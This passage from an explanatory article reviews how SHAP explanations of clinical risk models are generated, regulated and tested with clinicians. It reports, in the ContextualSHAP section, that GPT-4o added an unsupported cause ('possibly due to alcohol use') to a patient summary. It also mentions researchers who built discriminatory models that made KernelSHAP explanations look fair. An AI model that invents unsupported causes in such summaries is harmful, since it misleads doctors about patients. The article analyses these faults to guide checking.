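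In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built a software package that sends SHAP values and charts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns an explanation. A developer can supply plain names for the features, a description of the model's purpose, and the reader's language and level of expertise. They tested it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. Five laypeople and two doctors rated their understanding from 1 to 5 with SHAP charts alone, with charts plus text from a prompt that only asked for an explanation, and with charts plus text from the package.

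| Group | Charts alone | With generic text | With text from the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

With only two doctors, a difference of 0.3 points means nothing. Both groups may also have rated longer explanations higher because they looked more complete. The doctors' comments are more useful. They said they could read the charts without help and wanted any text to be short. A 2025 experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians, which added a clinical explanation to SHAP charts, is much stronger evidence on whether such text is worth including.

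### When the text adds a cause

A written summary can add claims that have no basis in the prediction model's data, as in a sample output that Dwiyanti and colleagues print. One patient had a very high level of GGT, a liver enzyme, which raised the predicted risk by 0.20. The summary, generated by GPT-4o, attributes this to liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The prediction model had no information about alcohol. GPT-4o added it because its training data included the fact that drinking can raise GGT. The patients with liver disease in this data set had hepatitis C, so a doctor who followed the suggestion might have looked for the wrong cause.

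The added mention of alcohol is hard to spot because it is medically correct. A reader who knows that alcohol raises GGT will probably find the explanation more convincing, even though alcohol had nothing to do with the prediction. The package already instructs the language model to treat the output as a prediction and not a diagnosis. It also defines the symbols on the chart, because earlier versions had sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's own. The language model mentioned alcohol despite these instructions.

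*CHiRPE* has a related problem because its language model writes from the interview excerpt and does not receive the SHAP values. A summary can therefore describe accurately what a young person said about guilt but emphasize a remark that hardly affected the classifier. The team checked the summaries with software that tests whether one text contradicts another, and it flagged 6.76% of statements as contradictions. That check would not have caught the mention of alcohol, which does not contradict the patient's data.

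A team that wants to use generated text can check it in several ways:

1. Give the language model only the features, their values and their SHAP values, and keep the rest of the record out of the request. This removes one source of extra causes, though not the language model's own medical knowledge.

2. Require every statement to name the table row it comes from. Software can then delete statements without a row and flag any disease, drug or habit that isn't among the model's inputs.

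3. Compare the numbers, directions and order in the text with the SHAP values. A factor with a negative value must not appear as a reason for high risk.

4. Change one SHAP value and generate the text again. If creatinine's contribution falls to zero and the text still lists creatinine as a main reason, the language model is writing what it expects of a sick patient instead of reporting the explanation.

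5. Have clinicians read a sample of summaries and mark everything the model could not have known, including statements that are medically true.

For a ward display, a fixed template is probably enough. For the child in the table above, it could read: "Estimated risk 11% (average 2%). Main increases: low blood pressure (44 mmHg), lactate 4.1 mmol/L. Main decrease: blood pressure up since last night." The software fills in the blanks from the table, so the summary can't include anything that isn't there. It is less fluent than a colleague's summary, and it leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

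### Asking questions instead of reading a chart

Barbu and colleagues compared a conversational assistant, which lets clinicians type questions such as "Why is this patient's risk high?", to a dashboard with tabs for charts and sliders. Both explained the same decision tree, which predicts heart disease with 80% accuracy, and both offered SHAP values, counterfactuals and "what if" changes. Any difference should therefore come from the form of the explanation.

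The assistant's design avoids the alcohol problem. A language model reads the question and chooses which of 20 functions to run, but never receives the results. The software displays the results in fixed templates, so the language model can't reword or embellish them. Patient data also stay inside the hospital's system unless someone types them into a question.

The study recruited ten people with backgrounds in healthcare but excluded five because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation, apparently for the €25 gift card. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a medical student and students of public health and physiotherapy. Each answered six questions with each tool, and the order varied between participants.

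One question was which feature contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. Four of the five participants answered correctly with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that was most important across all patients, because the dashboard showed that ranking next to the patient's own explanation. The sample is tiny, but the mistake is easy to understand, and a ward display can avoid it by leaving the overall ranking off the screen that explains an individual patient's prediction.

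Participants rated the assistant higher for ease of use, clarity and understanding, typically by two points out of five. They rated trust and willingness to use it in future about the same. All three interviewees wanted one tool combining both forms. One item asked about the model in one set of questions and about the data in the other, so its scores aren't comparable.

When asked to describe the risk model, one participant named "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the language model running the conversation. Someone who confuses the two may trust a weak risk model because the conversation is fluent. The screen should therefore always show the risk model's name and accuracy.

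The assistant can also answer the wrong question. In a separate test with 343 requests, the language model used in the study chose the right function with the right details 87% of the time. Fifteen of the requests conflicted with the earlier conversation, so the assistant should have asked for clarification instead of running a function. It handled only two of them correctly. On a ward, a doctor who has moved to the next bed and types "why is her risk so high?" could receive an accurate explanation of another child's prediction. The Estonian system lists the function it ran, but a busy doctor may not read that line. The assistant should therefore take the patient's identity from the open record and show it above every answer.

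### What regulators expect clinicians to be able to review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which decision support software does not count. The guidance is final but not binding. The FDA published it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials.

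Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that a health professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently and not rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide several kinds of information for this purpose. The right-hand column lists possible places for each kind in a display like the one in Pittsburgh.

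| Information FDA recommends | Possible place |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | A line under the predicted risk |
| Required inputs, why they matter and how good the data must be | The raw-value table, with a linked explanation |
| How the developers built and tested the model, on which patients and with what results, in plain language | A page one click away |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values | Warnings beside the affected factors |

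A SHAP chart alone would cover little of this. FDA also wants the inputs to have a meaning that the user understands, and "Cr change from min > 0.35" would probably not meet that standard. It wants recommendations to be based on "inputs that do not omit material information", and a model that uses coma scores but has no data on sedation arguably fails that test. The agency warns against overloading the reader and suggests putting the most important information first with more detail available, which is much like what the Pittsburgh participants asked for.

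The Pittsburgh model would probably count as a device no matter how good its display was. FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Its examples of regulated software include a tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours and one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate action. A hospital that used the Pittsburgh predictions only to plan its rounds would have a better case for exemption, but it would be hard to argue that a 24-hour warning of death isn't urgent. The list of information is still a sensible minimum for a device.

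The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which generally include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output.

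These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), dated 29 July, reports that the amendments are in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that the requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For high-risk systems that the Act lists by field of use, such as education or access to essential services, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

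Neither FDA nor the Act requires SHAP or any other particular method. Under Article 14, a doctor looking at the sedated child's prediction would need to know that the model has no medication data and be free to disregard the prediction. The hospital can print a note beside the coma score saying that the model lacks this data.

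## Checking the explanation before clinicians rely on it

A note beside the coma score warns clinicians about a known fault. Other faults are harder to find because the explanation looks reasonable. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, recount a case from a study of a corporate data science team. Managers judged a new model useful based only on its list of important features, several of which matched their business intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use complex mathematics and can find things people don't fully understand. The managers therefore counted the expected features in the model's favour without counting the odd ones against it.

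Clinicians in Pittsburgh were more critical and caught real problems, but they could only catch a faulty explanation if it conflicted with what they knew. The checks below are for developers to run before the display reaches a ward.

### Features that rise and fall together

The table compares three invented models that predict a child's risk of death from two yes/no features, high creatinine and high urea. In the reference data, 90% of patients have neither and 10% have both. All three models predict a 2% risk for a child with neither and 22% for a child with both. The baseline risk is therefore 4%, and the SHAP values for a child with both add up to 18 percentage points. The models differ only in their predictions for children with only one high value, and the data contain no such children.

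| Model | Predicted risk, only creatinine high | Predicted risk, only urea high | Marginal SHAP (creatinine, urea) | Conditional SHAP (creatinine, urea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores urea | 22% | 2% | +18, 0 | +9, +9 |
| Uses both equally | 12% | 12% | +9, +9 | +9, +9 |
| Erratic on mixed cases | 80% | 2% | +44, −26 | +9, +9 |

The methods in the last two columns fill in a withheld value differently. Marginal SHAP takes it from any reference patient, while conditional SHAP takes it only from reference patients who resemble this child on the features that the software has kept.

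In the third model, marginal SHAP pairs the child's high creatinine with a normal urea nine times out of ten, so the expected prediction is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 22%, or about 74%. Adding the child's real urea lowers it to 22%, a drop of 52 points. Urea changes nothing when it is added first, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, is −26 points. A doctor would conclude that high urea protects the child, based only on the model's output for patients with high creatinine and normal urea, who do not exist.

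The same problem can arise with real models. The Pittsburgh features included a test's latest value, its lowest value and the change between them. If a child's creatinine went from 0.4 to 0.9, the rise must be 0.5, but software that withholds only the rise may replace it with another patient's rise of 2.6. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved well on the artificial ones, so that KernelSHAP's explanations made the models look fair.

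Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations of patient values, but it gives urea 9 points in a model that ignores urea. Some researchers call that a paradox. Others want this behavior because it can expose a feature that stands in for something the model should not use. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and measurements from one sick child are never independent.

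Duplicate features cause a further problem for conditional SHAP. Suppose the developers add an exact copy of creatinine to the model for the child whose coma score received 12 points and creatinine 6. The predictions stay the same, but by the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive, each copy of creatinine now gets 2.3 points and the coma score gets 13.3. Creatinine's total therefore falls from 6 to 4.7. Treating both copies as one player before the calculation restores the original 12 and 6, but adding up their points afterwards does not. Simple group totals have this drawback, although they suit a ward display in other ways.

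A Pittsburgh participant suspected that two related contributors were inflating a risk. This is a known weakness of naive Bayes, though random forests don't necessarily share it. The SHAP bars would not show whether the risk was inflated, because SHAP divides up the model's prediction whether or not that prediction is correct.

Developers often choose between marginal and conditional SHAP by accident. Kumar and colleagues class KernelSHAP as marginal in practice, the original TreeSHAP as conditional, and a later variant of TreeSHAP as marginal. A hospital that changes its explainer could therefore change the bars for the same model and child. A team can calculate both versions for a few hundred patients, including everyone who died, and count how often the three largest feature groups differ. Where they differ, developers should look for related features and consider dropping one or treating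 the set as one player in the SHAP calculation. Marginal SHAP seems the better default for checking a model, provided developers also look at what the model predicts for the artificial patients that SHAP creates.

### Reading a contribution as a cause

Clinicians look at a SHAP plot for something to treat. One Pittsburgh participant judged the plot as a list of treatment targets, saying, "I don't think there's a lot I can do about most of that stuff". The participant who worried that colleagues would act on the listed factors explained that the plot "is just showing you how the model worked".

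A SHAP contribution can mislead clinicians even about how the model behaves. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* and the score both average 0 across the population. A person with *x* = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and SHAP assigns all of it to *x*. That person might see a positive contribution and an above-average *x* and raise *x* further to improve the score, but at *x* = 2 the score falls to 1. Potassium, temperature and many other clinical measurements are also best within a middle range.

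A SHAP explanation can also describe the model accurately but mislead clinicians about the patient. Suppose a model that predicts death uses the ventilator's oxygen setting. Staff turn the oxygen up for children who are struggling, so the model associates a high setting with death. Turning it down would lower the predicted risk and could kill the child. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even less often.

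SHAP isn't meant to identify causes, but clinicians may read it that way because their job is to intervene, so the designer of a ward display has to deal with the misreading. The easiest remedy is to change the wording. "Why the model estimated 20%" is a better heading than "Risk factors" or "What is driving the risk". A fixed line under the chart could read "Changing these values may not change the child's risk". Features that reflect treatment should look different from the rest, for example with the label "set by staff" beside the oxygen level.

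The other remedy is training, which Pittsburgh participants asked for. One said that most people hadn't known how to use the Rothman index, an existing score of a patient's condition. However, Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Nurses with half an hour of instruction are unlikely to do better. Cases such as the oxygen setting will probably teach them more than a definition of SHAP would.

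Before launch, two or three clinicians can go through the feature list and mark every item that a treatment or a staff decision can determine. The developers then find the test patients for whom a marked feature ranks among the top three. They should either put a label or a note beside the bar for each of these features or remove the feature from the model.

### Whether the bars reflect the model

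Barda chose SHAP over LIME based on tests of speed and fidelity (measured by the gap between explanation and prediction). The tests used a naive Bayes classifier with 32 features for readmission and a logistic regression with 29 features for infant death, but not the random forest that the clinicians later discussed.

LIME's gap was smallest when the explanation had somewhere between five and ten features. Barda concluded that no setting was likely to suit every patient, so a LIME display would also have to show an estimate of its error. The speed difference was largest for infant death, where SHAP took about four seconds to produce 500 explanations with 5,000 samples each and LIME took about 15 minutes.

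On the infant data, SHAP unexpectedly ran faster with more samples, taking 0.05 seconds per patient with 500 samples and 0.01 with 5,000. This is probably because the software gives a share of zero to any feature that matches the reference patient, here a single artificial median patient. That left few features, so 5,000 samples probably covered every coalition and let the software skip an extra selection step.

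All three sets of marginal shares in the table above add up to 18, so even the explanation with −26 for urea would get a perfect fidelity score. A stricter test is to replace the patient's features with reference values one at a time, starting with the feature that has the largest bar, and record how quickly the prediction changes. If replacing them in random order changes the prediction just as quickly, the ranking is of little use. This test also creates artificial patients, so a poor result may come from how the model behaves on them.

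### The formal case against SHAP

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

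A hypothetical alarm shows the conflict with SHAP. It sounds if lactate, creatinine or both are high. The four combinations of high and normal values are equally common, so it sounds for 75% of patients. One child has high lactate and normal creatinine. The high lactate alone triggers the alarm, so creatinine is irrelevant. Yet SHAP assigns +37.5 percentage points to lactate and −12.5 to creatinine. If only the normal creatinine is known, it lowers the chance of an alarm from 75% to 50%, whereas if the high lactate is already known, creatinine changes nothing. SHAP averages these two changes, −25 and 0, to get −12.5.

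Here the irrelevant feature at least has the shorter bar. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows worse cases, in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger share than a relevant one, or a relevant feature gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no models with any number of inputs, and warns that this could mislead people about the causes of a prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports the same faults in models that predict a number.

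One defense of SHAP is that it and relevance answer different questions. SHAP measures how much a value moves the expected prediction when other values may be unknown, and −12.5 is correct by that measure. Relevance concerns only what could still change this child's alarm. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defense. The paper questions whether anyone could give the numbers a meaning that would not mislead a decision-maker, and it quotes an earlier justification of Shapley values that said a feature with no influence would get a value of zero. The two sides disagree about whether "influence" means influence on this child's alarm or on the alarms of children in general. A doctor asking about one child will usually mean the former, so the critics have a point about how people will read the chart.

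The critics have since softened their conclusion. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep Shapley values but propose a new definition of SHAP scores. A simple version would score a coalition 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the alarm example, lactate would then get all the credit and creatinine none. For a model that outputs a percentage, someone would first have to decide how close to 20% an output must be to count as the same prediction.

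The proofs show that such models exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* does not establish which kinds of model are affected or how often.

Kumar and colleagues object to a different part of the theory, the additivity condition behind the Shapley value. It requires each feature's share for the sum of two models to equal the sum of its shares for the separate models. This suits models that add up separate effects but gives strange results for others. If a score is the product of independent features that each average zero, all the features get equal shares whatever their values. With values of 10 and 0.5, the score is 5 and each feature gets 2.5. The equal split is defensible, since the expected score is zero when only one value is known, but it doesn't show which measurement is extreme. Kumar and colleagues would limit Shapley-based explanations to narrow settings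 where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

To test for the problem, a team can have software take each alert in the test data, change one top-ranked feature at a time to every plausible value, and record whether the alert would stop. With banded features, this takes at most several hundred runs of the model per child. The software should also change the top features in pairs, because if lactate and creatinine are both high, changing either one alone leaves the alert on. If changing a feature with a large bar never affects the alert in these trials, the team should examine that bar more closely before clinicians see it.

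### When two explanations disagree

A hospital that runs two explanation methods on the same prediction will often get different explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. In their view, the question of which method is correct usually has no answer until someone says which requirements matter.

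Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked clinicians how much it bothers them when explanation methods disagree. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for 45 to 60 minutes each. They showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs would trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each of two real patients, the prototype displayed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. In one case, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the other method did not list it. In the other case, both methods listed that vital sign but ranked it differently.

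The disagreement was not a major concern as long as the alert was accurate. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and then examine the patient. One doctor pointed out that in medicine, different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. But three participants said that ambiguous factors could confuse them. Twelve of the 14 linked trust to whether the tool agreed with their own thinking, and one doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth".

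This offers only limited reassurance, because every alert in the study was correct and the clinicians never saw a false alarm with a plausible explanation. If they favour explanations that fit what they already believe, they would miss a wrong prediction that came with a familiar explanation. An explanation that matches the later alarm may also be wrong, because the model may have relied on another measurement that happened to change first. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool, but this is a prediction, since none of the 14 clinicians had used an AI-driven tool.

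In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of SHAP, keeping the rest of the screen the same. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Most of the cases were non-medical, covering card fraud, credit and income prediction, but one of the five data sets concerned health risks in pregnancy. Participants saw the model's score and, except in the control condition, a chart of the four largest SHAP values with short written reasons. They then decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

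No version reliably improved accuracy over the control or saved time on the slowest cases. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50%. One was conditional SHAP, and another used a single average case as the reference, much like the median patient in Barda's test. Because these versions raised confidence without reliably improving accuracy, they could encourage over-reliance.

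Participants found the clearest version of SHAP to be the one that fills in each withheld value separately, using a different case each time. This breaks every relationship between features and produces the most impossible combinations, so clarity is a poor guide to which version to trust. Technical scores could not replace participants' ratings either, since explanations that concentrated on few features scored lower on confidence and none of the usual measures was associated with higher clarity. The participants were not clinicians judging sick patients, but the result is a reason not to choose a SHAP version by asking a focus group which one looks best.

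A hospital should therefore choose one version before launch, state its reasons, and show only that version on the ward. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of assumptions for studies to report. A similar checklist for the hospital would cover how the software fills in withheld values, who the reference patients are, what scale the contributions use, how features are grouped and which software version is in use. Developers can still run a second method in the background and review the patients for whom the two methods' main factors differ.

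### A model that clinicians can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of this checking by using a readable model instead of explaining a complex one. In the 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. Where the features have clear meanings, a readable model often predicts about as well as a complex one. When it does, a hospital that chooses the complex model risks misleading explanations for little or no gain in accuracy.

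The eight-feature logistic regression in Pittsburgh, which nearly matched the forest, fits that argument well. Each feature's contribution comes directly from the model's arithmetic, so nobody has to borrow values from other patients or choose between marginal and conditional SHAP. The formal objection also matters much less when a doctor can see the rule. For example, a doctor who can read "Alarm if lactate or creatinine is high" doesn't need a bar for the normal creatinine.

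Some faults would remain. If the eight features included both creatinine and urea, the regression could split the weight between them almost arbitrarily. Clinicians could mistake a weight for a treatment effect just as easily, perhaps more easily, because the display would look like a familiar bedside score.

There is also experimental evidence that readable models don't always make people better judges. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, quoted by Kumar and colleagues, people who saw a clear model with few features could predict its output better, but they were no better at following it when that would have helped. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Some models, such as those that process interview transcripts or hours of continuous measurements, can't easily be reduced to eight features.

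A readable model needs as much testing with clinicians as a SHAP chart does, but it has fewer ways to go wrong. A sensible rule is to build the readable model first and replace it only if a complex one does clearly better on new patients. Under that rule, the Pittsburgh team would have kept its eight-feature regression.

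## Testing whether clinicians understand the explanation

A hospital that kept the eight-feature regression would still have to find out whether clinicians could read its display. Studies of this question often fail to distinguish between liking an explanation, saying one understands it, and reading it correctly, though each needs a different kind of measurement.

| Result | Usual instruments | What a good score shows |
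|---|---|---|
| People like it | Rankings, satisfaction scales | They would probably accept the display |
| People say they understand it | Likert items (statements that people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement), causability scale | They don't feel confused |
| People read it correctly | Questions with right answers | They can get the tested information from the display |

The standard questionnaires combine understanding with other qualities in one score. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale covers understanding, level of detail, usefulness, accuracy and trust, so an attractive chart can score well overall even if some people misread it. In the System Causability Scale, which Andreas Holzinger and others published in 2020, people rate ten statements from 1 to 5. One is that the explanation helped them understand causality. Agreeing raises the score, but SHAP values don't identify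 causes, so agreeing is a mistake when the explanation is a SHAP chart.

### Liking the explanation

The SHAP chart was the favourite in the cardiovascular interviews by Haas and colleagues, and 14 of the 15 professionals said it helped them understand the prediction. Yet seven, including at least six of those 14, were unclear at some point about what the chart's values meant. A cardiologist with 25 years of experience said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is".

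Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion. Few participants asked for details about SHAP values, which the researchers take as a sign that clinicians don't always need much technical instruction. But people who haven't noticed a misunderstanding have no reason to ask about it. Six participants, for example, mistook the three alternative scenarios in the counterfactual table for three measurements taken one after another.

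Some of the praise for SHAP may also come from clinicians misreading the chart. When interviewers asked what each explanation conveyed about the reliability of the prediction, nine participants responded positively about the SHAP chart. The chart can show that the model used sensible factors, but not how often the model is right. Another cardiologist said, "I'd factor this into medication dosing". The length of a laboratory value's bar doesn't justify that, though the value itself might. Both responses would raise the chart's score on a satisfaction scale.

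Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, compared SHAP with two alternatives at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. The task was to predict whether a patient with COVID-19 needed to stay in hospital or could go home. One alternative, AraucanaXAI, grows a small decision tree from cases similar to the patient's, readable as a series of if-then rules. The other was a Bayesian network, a separate model whose structure people can inspect directly, so it needs no added explanation. Five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine watched a training video. Each then reviewed ten real cases and rated from 1 to 6 whether each explanation was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them decide.

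SHAP scored highest on both statements. The infectious disease specialists chose it as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their answers. The emergency specialists chose it in 44% of theirs and AraucanaXAI in 36%. One emergency doctor, thinking aloud during the survey, liked that AraucanaXAI's tree resembled emergency doctors' mental flowcharts. Each specialty had only five participants, so one person with a strong preference could shift these percentages by up to 20 points.

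Two doctors rated the explanations for each patient, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods. The ratings therefore depend a good deal on who gives them. Doctors who found an explanation understandable also tended to find it useful. This may mean that clear explanations are more helpful, or only that people who like a chart rate it highly on everything.

The doctors also agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which half of the predictions were wrong. They must therefore have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Bergomi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of over-reliance. The result is a warning, but the study's design makes the cause hard to identify. All the doctors saw the five correct predictions first, which could have built up their confidence in the model. They gave their opinion only after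 seeing all three explanations, and nobody judged the cases without any. The researchers also counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions were probably close calls.

### Saying that one understands it

The largest of these comparisons among practising clinicians is *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 39 hospital staff in Wisconsin and Chicago: 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role. The model was a neural network that estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 55 features measured repeatedly during the stay.

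Each participant reviewed five synthetic patients, which the researchers made by altering real records. They first saw a table of the patient's values and ranked the five features that best indicated high risk. They then saw three explanations in random order. One gave a relevance score for each feature at each time, another showed changes in the patient's values that would bring the risk below the model's top 5%, and the third was an if-then rule. After each explanation, participants could change their ranking, and they rated their trust and understanding from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

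The relevance scores came from Integrated Gradients, not SHAP. This method moves in small steps from a baseline patient to the real one and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each feature along the way. It needs the model's gradients, so it suits neural networks but could not explain a random forest like the one in Pittsburgh. The display used line graphs rather than a tornado plot, with one graph for each of five to seven features and red bars marking the important readings.

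| Measure | Relevance scores | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features whose rank the participant changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The first three rows give average ratings, with the statements paraphrased. Relevance scores came first on all four measures, and their lead was statistically significant on each after adjustment for differences between participants and cases. But the adjusted lead in the ratings was only 0.17 to 0.23 points on a scale four points wide, equivalent to about one person in five choosing the next answer up. When participants rated each type in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. For understanding the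 explanation, rules were now rated almost as high as relevance scores, at 0.82 against 0.85.

Participants rated the explanations for the third patient 0.24 points harder to understand than those for the first, as large a difference as that between relevance scores and rules. A study with a single patient could easily mistake one effect for the other. Participants who trusted such models more also said they understood the explanations better, by 0.34 points for each point of initial trust, so self-ratings partly measure attitudes to AI.

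The study didn't check these ratings against a test, and the relevance scores were not easy to interpret. In Brown and colleagues' example, the oxygen level at 25.8 hours has a score of 4.5, which means it raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average reading did. A nurse could misread the score as 4.5 percentage points and still rate the chart as perfectly clear.

The change in rankings is a better measure because it records what people did. On average, seeing an explanation changed the rank of 0.68 features. This shows that the explanations influenced the rankings, but not that they improved them. The researchers chose the 13 features in the initial table, out of 55, because they appeared in the explanations, so participants could not start from a feature that every explanation had left out.

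The trust ratings have a similar limit. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants never saw an explanation of a doubtful prediction. More trust is good only if the model's predictions are reliable. A more useful test would include some wrong predictions and compare clinicians' trust in those with their trust in correct ones. An explanation that raises trust in both equally doesn't help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones.

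Nurses and physicians differed in how important they thought it was to have explanations. Before seeing any cases, nurses rated the importance at 1.0 and physicians at 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. Afterwards, nurses were still at 1.0, while physicians had risen to 1.89. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow protocols that an explanation is less likely to change, and they point to the similar contrast in Pittsburgh, but they didn't test this idea. Role and hospital also overlapped, since 16 of the 21 nurses worked in Wisconsin and 10 of the 17 physicians in Chicago. Role made no significant difference to trust, understanding or changes in ranking, so the survey offers no evidence that nurses find relevance scores harder to follow.

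Participants distinguished the three types of explanation more sharply in their written comments than in their ratings. Fifteen of the 24 comments on relevance scores were positive, compared with four of 23 on counterfactuals and five of 25 on rules. Thirty of the 39 participants preferred to see only the top few features, and 18 wanted more than one type of explanation together. These answers come only from people who finished the survey, which took 48 minutes on average. Another 23 people started it but did not finish, perhaps including some who found the explanations confusing.

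### Twelve approving cardiologists

Many papers that introduce a new system finish with a small survey in which clinicians approve of its explanations. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that detects abnormal heartbeats. Software computes SHAP values for each beat and passes the main factors to a language model, which writes a short report. Twelve cardiologists read sample reports, and 11 said the reports increased their trust. Ten found the explanation of the abnormal beat clear, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

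Khalid and colleagues treat the 11 out of 12 result as confirmation that the reports solve the "black box" problem. They report a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 99.8%. For the nine who would use the system, the interval is 42.8% to 94.5%, so most cardiologists could still be uncomfortable with it.

The survey's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. A larger sample would narrow the intervals but wouldn't fix this. Nobody rated the same predictions with the heart tracing alone, with a bar chart, or with a fluent report that had nothing to do with the model. The cardiologists' ratings may reflect the SHAP values, the clear writing or politeness towards the colleagues who built the system. The sample reports also described easy cases. One was a textbook normal beat, and the other was a very wide beat with an inverted wave, which a cardiologist would probably recognise without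 help.

Even a comparison group of the same size would have helped little, because it could have detected a difference only if the alternative was very poor. If 11 of 12 cardiologists approved of the SHAP reports, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level (Fisher's exact test) only if five or fewer of the 12 in the other group approved of the alternative.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review of 51 studies, found that clinicians considered explanations useful in 20 of 22 explicit assessments. The review concludes that clinicians consistently value explanations when researchers measure usefulness rigorously. The question may instead be too easy to pass, and if almost every explanation gets a good mark, the mark can't help a team choose between them. Comparisons are more informative. Of 18 studies in the review that asked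 clinicians to compare methods, 14 found a clear preference. Clinicians don't always approve, and in one study radiologists rated every method poorly for prostate scans.

The comparison can be simple. Using invented patients, a team could show some clinicians the real SHAP chart and others a chart in the same format with a different patient's bars. If both groups say they understand the explanation and trust the model more, the ratings measure the chart's appearance.

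### Reading the explanation correctly

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, asked people how well they understood an explanation and what it meant. The explanations were for QCancer, a British tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. The 94 members of the public and 69 medical students each read four fictitious cases, two with SHAP charts and two with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Half the participants saw Occlusion-1 as a chart and the other half as a list of sentences.

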